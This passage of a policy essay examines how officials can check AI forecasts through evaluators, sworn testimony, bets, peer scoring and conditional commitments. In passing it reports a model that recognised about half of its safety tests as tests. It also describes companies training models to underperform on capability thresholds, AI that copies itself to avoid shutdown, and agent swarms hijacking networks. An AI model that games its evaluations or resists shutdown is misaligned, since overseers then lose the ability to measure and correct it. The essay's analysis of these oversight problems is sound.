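Unlike evaluators, legislators have the power to demand answers. A witness who knowingly lies to Congress under oath commits a crime. The threat of prosecution helps deter lies about documents and events but, like a fine, is nearly useless for deterring witnesses from stating probabilities they don't believe.

Rival witnesses help officials check claims when they know enough to correct each other. If a forecaster misstates the number of agents in an attack, someone from the company can give the right one. But Altman did not attend the September hearing, so the people best placed to contradict the other witnesses were missing. Two outsiders can also argue about AI-run research when neither has seen any.

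Kelsey Piper suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thezvi has endorsed the idea. METR's full report runs to about 100 pages. A committee could read it in a closed session, which would address McCandlish's worry about giving rivals a roadmap if nobody leaked it. The members would need staff who could follow the technical parts, or they would still have to ask METR what the evidence meant.

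More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which summarises published research and identifies questions on which specialists disagree. An official can use it to check whether a witness's claim is mainstream or unusual. Its contributors did not rerun most of the experiments it describes, and they can only summarise what companies and researchers have released. The report came out in February, before Mythos and the attack on Hugging Face, so an official who relied on it in the autumn would have missed the evidence that Congress was arguing about.

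### The checkers' own incentives

AI companies don't pay METR, but they give it free tokens, the units by which they charge for using their models. This is a modest benefit compared with an auditor's fee, and losing access to the models would probably hurt METR more than losing the free tokens.

An evaluator has to worry about the company's reaction as well as the officials', because the company can end its access. The company will immediately notice if a report is too harsh, but officials may never learn that a report was too gentle. METR wrote that its willingness to criticise Anthropic's redactions could affect its future access to companies. It published the criticism anyway, which is some evidence of its independence, but a smaller organisation with a single corporate partner might not have done so.

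There are also few evaluators. Besides its work with AI companies, METR is a partner of the UK AI Security Institute, a member of a consortium run by NIST and a technical adviser to the European AI Office. This spreads scarce expertise, but when officials in London, Washington and Brussels agree, they may have got much of their view from the same few people, in which case their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

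Outside evaluators depend on insiders who are willing to talk. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said an investigation found they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information, which it called a breach of trust. The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that all three dispute that account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside evaluator, and replied that talking to METR was his job.

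OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Outsiders can't tell who is right, because the messages and the findings of the investigation are not public. Companies need rules about confidential information, and an employee can break them with good intentions. But the effect on other employees may not depend on who is right. The three researchers said they feared that what the company said about their dismissal had discouraged open disagreement about safety. If staff now think that a frank conversation with an evaluator could end their careers, they will tell evaluators less, and people who read the evaluators' reports won't be able to see what is missing.

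OpenAI signed its agreements with embedded assessors about a month later. Those agreements would be worth more if they protected employees who speak to the assessors, and if someone other than OpenAI decided whether a conversation had broken the rules.

### Testing a forecast or only the facts behind it

| Method | What it can establish now | What it could do for a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | That a theorem follows from its assumptions | Nothing, unless the forecast was that someone would prove it |
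| Government testing | What a model does under stated conditions | Repeat the same test on the forecast date |
| Accredited audit | Whether a company followed a standard | Confirm the records that decide the outcome |
| Embedded evaluation | How a company uses AI in its own research | Judge whether a company has automated its research |
| Sworn testimony | What a witness is prepared to assert as fact | Put the forecast and its definition on record |
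| International AI Safety Report | What published research supports | Show how far a forecast is from expert opinion |

Every method in the table deals mainly with the present. A forecast about 2028 usually rests on some claim about the present, such as how fast AI is now improving. Officials can reject the forecast if that claim is false, but confirming the claim doesn't give them enough reason to accept the forecast.

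According to METR, Anthropic now makes as much progress in one year as it used to make in two. If that is right and the pace stays the same, the company will make about 4.3 years of progress at the old rate between November 2026 and the end of 2028. It will make 2.8 years of progress if the pace falls to 1.3 times the old rate, and about ten if the pace doubles every year. Kokotajlo and a sceptic could agree on METR's measurement and still make very different forecasts for 2028, because they disagree about bottlenecks that nobody has reached yet.

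Evaluators can check some forecasts soon after they are made. The material METR saw at Anthropic included the company's own forecasts of how a future model would score. An evaluator who is still there when the company finishes training that model can compare the forecast with the actual score within months. Government testers could do the same with a forecast about hacking if they keep the old test and models have not already reached its maximum score.

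Even after their dates have passed, the most important forecasts will have to be checked by someone with access to the companies' research. Public test scores cannot show whether a company has a superhuman AI researcher, because the definition depends on whom the company would rather rely on. If companies have stopped granting that access by January 2029, when someone will need to judge whether the milestone has been reached, forecasters and sceptics may both keep insisting that they were right.

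## What can hold a forecaster to account before the forecast date arrives?

Officials who have to act before 2029 can't wait to see whether Kokotajlo or the sceptics were right about automated AI research. They can ask for something else, such as a prediction for next year, a bet, or a rule that takes effect only if a test finds a dangerous ability. Some of these help officials judge a forecaster's honesty, and others help them judge the forecaster's skill.

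| Device | What it tells officials about honesty | What it tells them about skill |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate indicators | Little | A good deal, within a year or so |
| Public logs and outside grading | Whether forecasters own up to old errors | Whether they revise when the evidence changes |
| Structured disagreement | Whether people change their minds when they said they would | Who understands the next few years better |
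| Scoring against peers | Little, if forecasters care about policy | Whether they can predict informed opinion |
| Bets and markets | Whether people believe their own numbers | A good deal, if there are many short bets |
| Costly acts | Whether people believe their own warnings | Almost nothing |
| Conditional commitments | Officials hardly need to know | Officials need to know only when they choose the trigger |

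### Signs to look for within a year

An *intermediate indicator* is something that a forecaster says should happen soon if a long-range claim is right. Suppose an official gives a 30% chance to a claim about AI in 2036. The forecaster names a result that has an 80% chance of appearing within a year if the claim is true and a 40% chance if it is false. By Bayes' rule, the official's belief should then move as follows:

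- If the result appears, it rises to (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4), or about 46%.
- If the result does not appear, it falls to (0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.6), or about 13%.

A forecaster can cheat most easily by naming a result that will probably happen anyway. If the result had a 75% chance of appearing even if the claim were false, seeing it should raise the official's belief only to 31%. The official should therefore ask the forecaster how likely the result is if the claim is true (the 80%) and ask a sceptic how likely it is if the claim is false (the 40%). A sceptic might exaggerate the second figure to make a success count for little, but that would also make a failure count for less. With 75% in place of 40%, a missing result would lower the official's belief only to 26%.

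Dario Amodei came close to offering an indicator in September 2026. Downes (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, quotes his worry that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one in July could be capable of taking over the whole internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The period ends in September 2027, soon enough for the same officials to remember the warning. But Amodei gave no probability, and he described only what a swarm could do. If no such botnet appears, officials won't know whether the agents lacked the ability or companies kept them under control. He could have given a probability that agents in a government laboratory would take over most of a sealed test network by September 2027.

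Indicators will probably work better for forecasts of timelines than for forecasts of danger. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, there was no clear link between short-term accuracy and beliefs about extinction. This suggests that most of the tournament's questions were poor indicators of catastrophe, because their answers were about equally likely whether or not the worried forecasters were right.

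### Public records and outside graders

Each edition of the State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends with about ten predictions for the next 12 months. The next edition grades them in their original wording. Of the 69 predictions graded so far, 33 were hits, 13 were partly right and 23 were misses. The hit rate is 48%, or 57% with half credit for those partly right.

The writers grade themselves, and they advise readers to treat the partial results with suspicion. Counting every partly right prediction as a hit would raise the success rate from 48% to 67%. Of the ten predictions made in 2025, two were right and five were partly right, so the success rate is between 20% and 70%, depending on how much credit the partial results get. The writers say they mostly choose unlikely events, in which case 48% may be an excellent result, but readers can't check this because the predictions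 don't include probabilities.

Forecasters who choose their own questions can improve their scores without improving their forecasts. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) proves this for the Brier score. To protect an average score of 0.16, a forecaster should skip every question on which the true probability is between 20% and 80%, even if they know that probability exactly. Correctly giving a coin toss a 50% chance, for example, always scores 0.25, which would worsen their average. Many of the questions that matter most to officials, such as whether companies will automate AI research by the end of 2028, fall within this range. A committee can avoid the problem by putting the same questions to every witness and recording who declined to answer.

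Late revisions can also make a forecaster look more accurate than they were. A forecaster might say 50% for three years and then 2% in the final week, when the event clearly won't happen. The last forecast alone has a Brier score of 0.0004, while the average score over the three years is about 0.25. A grader can use the average if a log records every change.

A sceptical reader suggested on the AI Futures Project's blog that Kokotajlo put a tracker of his changing forecast on the front page, because so many people thought he had confidently predicted 2027. A prominent tracker would have corrected them and might have prevented some of the newspaper errors about his dates.

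Logs also show when forecasters are slow to revise. METR's November study led several forecasters to bring their dates forward. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi complained that they should have made many of these changes months earlier, given what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying about their own pace. This criticism is fair for forecasters who ignored the companies' statements, but an official might reasonably prefer a forecaster who waits for outside evidence before believing a company.

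### Questions that opponents choose together

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. They were asked to find questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds about the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2100. The institute defined this as human extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy tiny for at least a million years. The worried group's median estimate of the risk was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%.

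The definition explained only part of the gap. When the institute asked about the chance that more than 60% of people would die within a five-year period, the sceptics' median estimate rose about eightfold to 1%, but the worried group's was 32%.

Neither group moved much towards the other's view. One of the best questions they found was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The institute estimated that the answer would, on average, narrow the 20-percentage-point gap between the groups by about one point.

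The figure is so small partly because honest people can't expect evidence to move them in a particular direction. In the indicator example, the official's estimate has a 52% chance of rising to 46% and a 48% chance of falling to 13%, which averages to the original 30%. Someone who honestly says 20% has also allowed for both answers. The gap closes only to the extent that the answer surprises one side more than the other, and the two groups didn't disagree enough about the years before 2030 for that to happen often.

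The exercise was still useful because it showed where the two groups disagreed. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30% to AI causing severe harm over the next thousand years, including large falls in population or wellbeing, and the worried group gave 40%. Much of their dispute was therefore about how soon AI could do such harm, and officials can gather evidence on that. But the exercise had only 22 participants, so its results can't be generalised to worried people or sceptics as a whole.

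Forecasters can cheat by promising to change their minds and then finding reasons not to. Officials can guard against this by asking them to write down in advance what probability they would give after each possible finding. Suppose a sceptic says that a finding of self-copying AI would raise their estimate to 5%. If METR reports such a finding and the sceptic still says 0.12%, officials have learned something about the sceptic's candour without waiting until 2100.

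### Scoring forecasters against each other

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) argues that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit existential risk badly because they give feedback on accuracy so slowly. It recommends also testing how well forecasters predict each other's judgements, a method called *reciprocal scoring*. In its simplest form, two groups answer the same question, and each group earns more the closer its median is to the other's. If every group expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one for them all to choose, as Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains.

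Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, tested the idea on questions that had answers. They randomly assigned 1,284 people recruited online to three groups. One group was paid according to its accuracy, another according to how well it predicted superforecasters' forecasts, and the third had neither incentive. The first two groups did about equally well, and both did better than the third.

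The result is encouraging, but officials face a harder problem. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, points out that the participants were predicting the answers of people they knew to be better forecasters, so they had good reason to treat the superforecasters' answers as a stand-in for the truth. Two panels of AI experts, equally unsure about extinction, would have no such reason. In a second study, two teams of experienced forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how many COVID-19 deaths various policies would prevent. The teams' medians were fairly similar, but nobody could check whether they were right.

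A 2025 study by Atanasov and others, which Lehmann reviews, is more relevant to rare dangers. In that study, scoring forecasters against the group's combined estimate improved the accuracy of their forecasts of unlikely events about as much as scoring them against the outcomes did.

The method can discourage people from sharing what only they know. Lehmann's example is a game in which two people win if they give a picture the same label. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to say "lynx" than "Iberian lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species. An AI company employee with private evidence for a 20% risk likewise does better to say 1% if the comparison group is likely to say 1%. The employee's best answer also depends on which group the official chooses. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' median forecast for extinction was about eight times the superforecasters',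 so the employee would have reason to give very different answers depending on which of the two was used.

Forecasters can also collude. In an experiment by Gao and others on a related method, online workers who played repeatedly soon coordinated on false answers that paid better than the truth. Workers who received a flat fee were more truthful. The game made collusion unusually easy, but many AI risk forecasters know each other, which gives them an advantage in colluding that the workers lacked.

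A more basic problem for policy advice is that these methods assume respondents care only about their reward and not about what the official does with their answers. A forecaster who wants strict rules, or a company that wants none, has another reason to misreport, and a small prize for agreeing with peers won't remove it. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 such methods and concluded that the evidence was too weak to recommend any of them for policy yet.

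Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose a market that may close at random after any forecast and pays most participants according to how close their forecasts were to the last one. The design relies on the last forecaster, who has seen the earlier forecasts, knowing more than the others. If everyone were guessing about extinction, the last forecaster would have learned only what the others had guessed.

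### Bets and markets

Bets can deter forecasters from stating probabilities they don't believe, even when no outcome would expose the misstatement. For example, a forecaster might say an event has a 50% chance of happening but privately believe the chance is 20%. If they have to bet $1,000 at even odds that it will happen, they can expect to lose 0.8 × $1,000 − 0.2 × $1,000 = $600. The expected loss is the same whether or not anyone discovers what they really believed.

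The stakes have to be large compared with what the forecaster could gain from being believed. A researcher might hesitate to risk $600, but for an AI company seeking a favourable law, even $600,000 would be a small lobbying expense.

Gary Marcus made such a bet in December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI. They listed ten hard tasks, such as writing a Pulitzer-quality book. Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, and Brundage will give $20,000 if it can't. Brundage could expect to come out ahead only if he thought his chance of winning was above 91%. Marcus only had to think it was below 91%, so the bet reveals much less about how sceptical he is.

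Bets are less attractive when the forecast date is further away. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if AGI arrives by 2050 sells for 50 cents, and a well-informed trader thinks it is worth 60. The trader expects to gain 20%, but over 24 years that is less than 0.8% a year. Almost any savings account would pay more, so the trader doesn't buy, and the price stays ten cents too low. On a one-year contract, the same pricing error would offer a 20% return and would probably not last long. A market can reduce this problem by paying interest on the money traders have staked.

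Bets on catastrophes have a worse problem, because the winner may not be alive to collect. Lehmann gives the example of a firm that will pay an employee at the end of the quarter for an accurate estimate of its risk of bankruptcy. The employee should report zero whatever the true risk, because a bankrupt firm won't pay. Traders in a market on human extinction have the same reason to bet against it.

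Someone who predicts the end of the world can bet on it if the other side pays first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that AI will kill everyone. Yudkowsky must repay $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 2030. This is equivalent to a 13-year loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation. Many people would accept such a loan without believing that the world was about to end, so the bet is weak evidence of Yudkowsky's sincerity. A higher repayment would have been stronger evidence, but it would have given Caplan more reason to worry about whether Yudkowsky could pay.

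Prediction markets can mislead officials who want to know what a policy would do. Suppose traders in one market forecast the damage from AI if Congress restricts it, and traders in another forecast the damage if Congress doesn't. Congress is more likely to act after a frightening incident, when the danger is greater than expected. Traders will allow for this, so the first forecast may be higher than the second even if restrictions would reduce the damage. An official who mistook the difference for the law's effect would reject a law that worked.

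### Resignations and a six-week delay

Forecasters can make a warning more credible by doing something that would be foolish if they didn't believe it. Suppose one in ten AI company employees who sincerely fear a catastrophe would resign over it and give up their shares, but only one in a hundred of those who merely claim to fear it would. An official who starts out 50% confident that an employee is sincere should become 91% confident if the employee resigns. If the employee stays, the official's confidence should fall only to 48%, since nine in ten sincere employees stay too. Critics who doubt worried researchers because they keep working at AI companies therefore have a weaker argument than it seems.

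A reader on the AI Futures Project's blog complained to Kokotajlo that someone who expected disaster within a few years would start a campaign organisation or try to become famous on TikTok. Kokotajlo answered that his skill was in forecasting and that other people would do advocacy better. He added that some critics accused him of panicking and others of not panicking enough. His reply is plausible, and his willingness to risk about $2 million when he left OpenAI is much better evidence of what he believes than his lack of a TikTok account.

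Resigning over a forecast doesn't show that the forecaster is right. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that Jacob Coxon, after resigning from Anthropic, told the BBC there was a strong chance that "we could all die in the immediate future" at the current rate of progress. Officials can't learn from his resignation what "strong chance" or "immediate future" means, or whether he is any good at estimating either.

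Companies can make sacrifices too. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage in which he called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

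*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. Anthropic's other research would continue during the six weeks, so the company would keep most of its progress.

| Measure | Median delay to full automation of AI research | Median delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
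|---|---|---|
| Anthropic waits 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| A law makes companies wait 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These estimates assume that the waits apply throughout the period of rapid progress. Anthropic has adopted the 14-day wait only as an experiment, and Amodei has proposed making the longer one law. The AI Futures Project wants a much longer slowdown than Amodei does, so it has some reason to emphasise how little the six weeks would achieve.

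An act is better evidence of sincerity the more it would hurt a company that didn't care about safety. Waiting six weeks could lose a company customers even if it delays dangerous AI by only two or three days, so having such a small effect matters less to the question of sincerity than it might appear. Slowing AI also wasn't the only aim, and better protection against theft of the model would be worth having even if dangerous AI arrived on the same day.

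However, outsiders can't easily tell how far the delay set Anthropic back, or even whether it happened. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside saw the original schedule or will see the training start. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining another model and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would expose such a blatant deception. Embedded evaluators could settle the question if Anthropic let them see the schedule.

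Tech Trenches also reports that the documents Anthropic filed on 26 October for its stock market listing had already mentioned a delay of more than a month. This makes the announcement less newsworthy but more believable, because a company can face legal action over a false statement to investors. The blog, which is generally scornful of Anthropic's warnings, therefore accepts that the company did postpone something.

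Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, but the rise is poor evidence of whether investors thought the delay was expensive. MSCI was adding the shares to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy them, and anyone who had read the October filing already knew about the delay.

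Other steps may have hurt Anthropic more. According to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the company was moving more than 100 additional employees, including senior technical leaders, to safety and security work. Amodei said in October that the company had held back Mythos from February to June and had probably lost much of a several-month lead. A four-month delay in releasing a finished product that customers want is likely to hurt more than a six-week delay in starting to train one.

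OpenAI has made a similar sacrifice. It paused its largest training run for a few weeks after finding that its Astra model was extremely good at hacking, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026). Outside testers later told the company they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, partly because it recognised about half of its tests as tests, and OpenAI released it anyway. Such a sacrifice shows what a company was willing to give up once, but officials would be unwise to assume it will do the same next time.

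### Rules that wait for a measurement

Officials can sometimes agree on a policy without deciding whose forecast to believe. In a *conditional commitment*, a company or government promises to take certain precautions if a model reaches a stated level of capability. In the talk *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, METR's Chris Painter said that one of the main uses of tests for dangerous capabilities is to set these thresholds.

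The *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a template on METR's website, is for companies whose models are not yet among the most advanced. A company using it regularly tests its best models for general ability and early signs of dangerous skills, and stricter measures take effect once a score passes a preset limit. The limits are deliberately low because simple tests are only a rough guide to danger.

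A conditional rule, which takes effect only if a model reaches a set threshold, should be easy for a sincere sceptic to accept. Suppose the rule would cost industry $10 billion if it took effect and almost nothing otherwise. A sceptic who thinks there is a 5% chance of it taking effect should expect it to cost $500 million, while someone who puts the chance at 60% should expect $6 billion. A company that assures officials that dangerous AI is decades away, but fights this rule as hard as one that would start tomorrow, may privately expect a model to reach the threshold soon, though it may also sincerely fear that a later government will lower the threshold.

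Fist and Khan make a related argument in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, written for the Institute for Progress, a think tank. They want the US government to prepare now for a possible slowdown of automated AI research, choosing policies that would do little harm if the risks prove overblown. The case for such preparations depends less on who is right about 2027 than the case for an immediate slowdown does.

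Companies can undermine a conditional commitment by rewriting it. 80,000 Hours reports that in 2025 OpenAI added a provision saying it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar safeguards. OpenAI's commitment could therefore weaken just when officials most needed it. A law that applied to every company would remove this justification for relaxing the requirements.

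A company can also keep a model's score below the threshold, for example by training it to do badly on the test or by making little effort to bring out its abilities. This may be easier to do and harder to detect if the model can recognise tests. Written risk reports are even easier to manipulate. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that any law could specify a report that would be hard for a determined company to game. He points out that Anthropic already has one safety framework to comply with a California law and another that it treats as its real policy.

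Some proposed triggers require judgement as well as measurement. Amodei wants the government to block models that reach certain levels of capability "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". A tester can measure the capability, but someone has to judge whether the safeguards are good enough, and forecasters and sceptics will disagree about that as much as about timelines. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* says a well-run risk-based system would be ideal, but warns that relying on subjective assessments makes such a system more vulnerable to a malicious or incompetent government. The project prefers limits on the computing power that companies devote to AI research, which inspectors could measure more directly.

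Even a purely technical threshold requires a short-range forecast. Suppose officials need a year to prepare safeguards, and the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months. They have to act three doublings early, when AI can complete tasks one-eighth as long as those they consider dangerous. If the length doubles every eight months instead, they can wait until AI can complete tasks about 35% as long. Officials can check forecasters' records on year-ahead estimates of progress like these while still in office.
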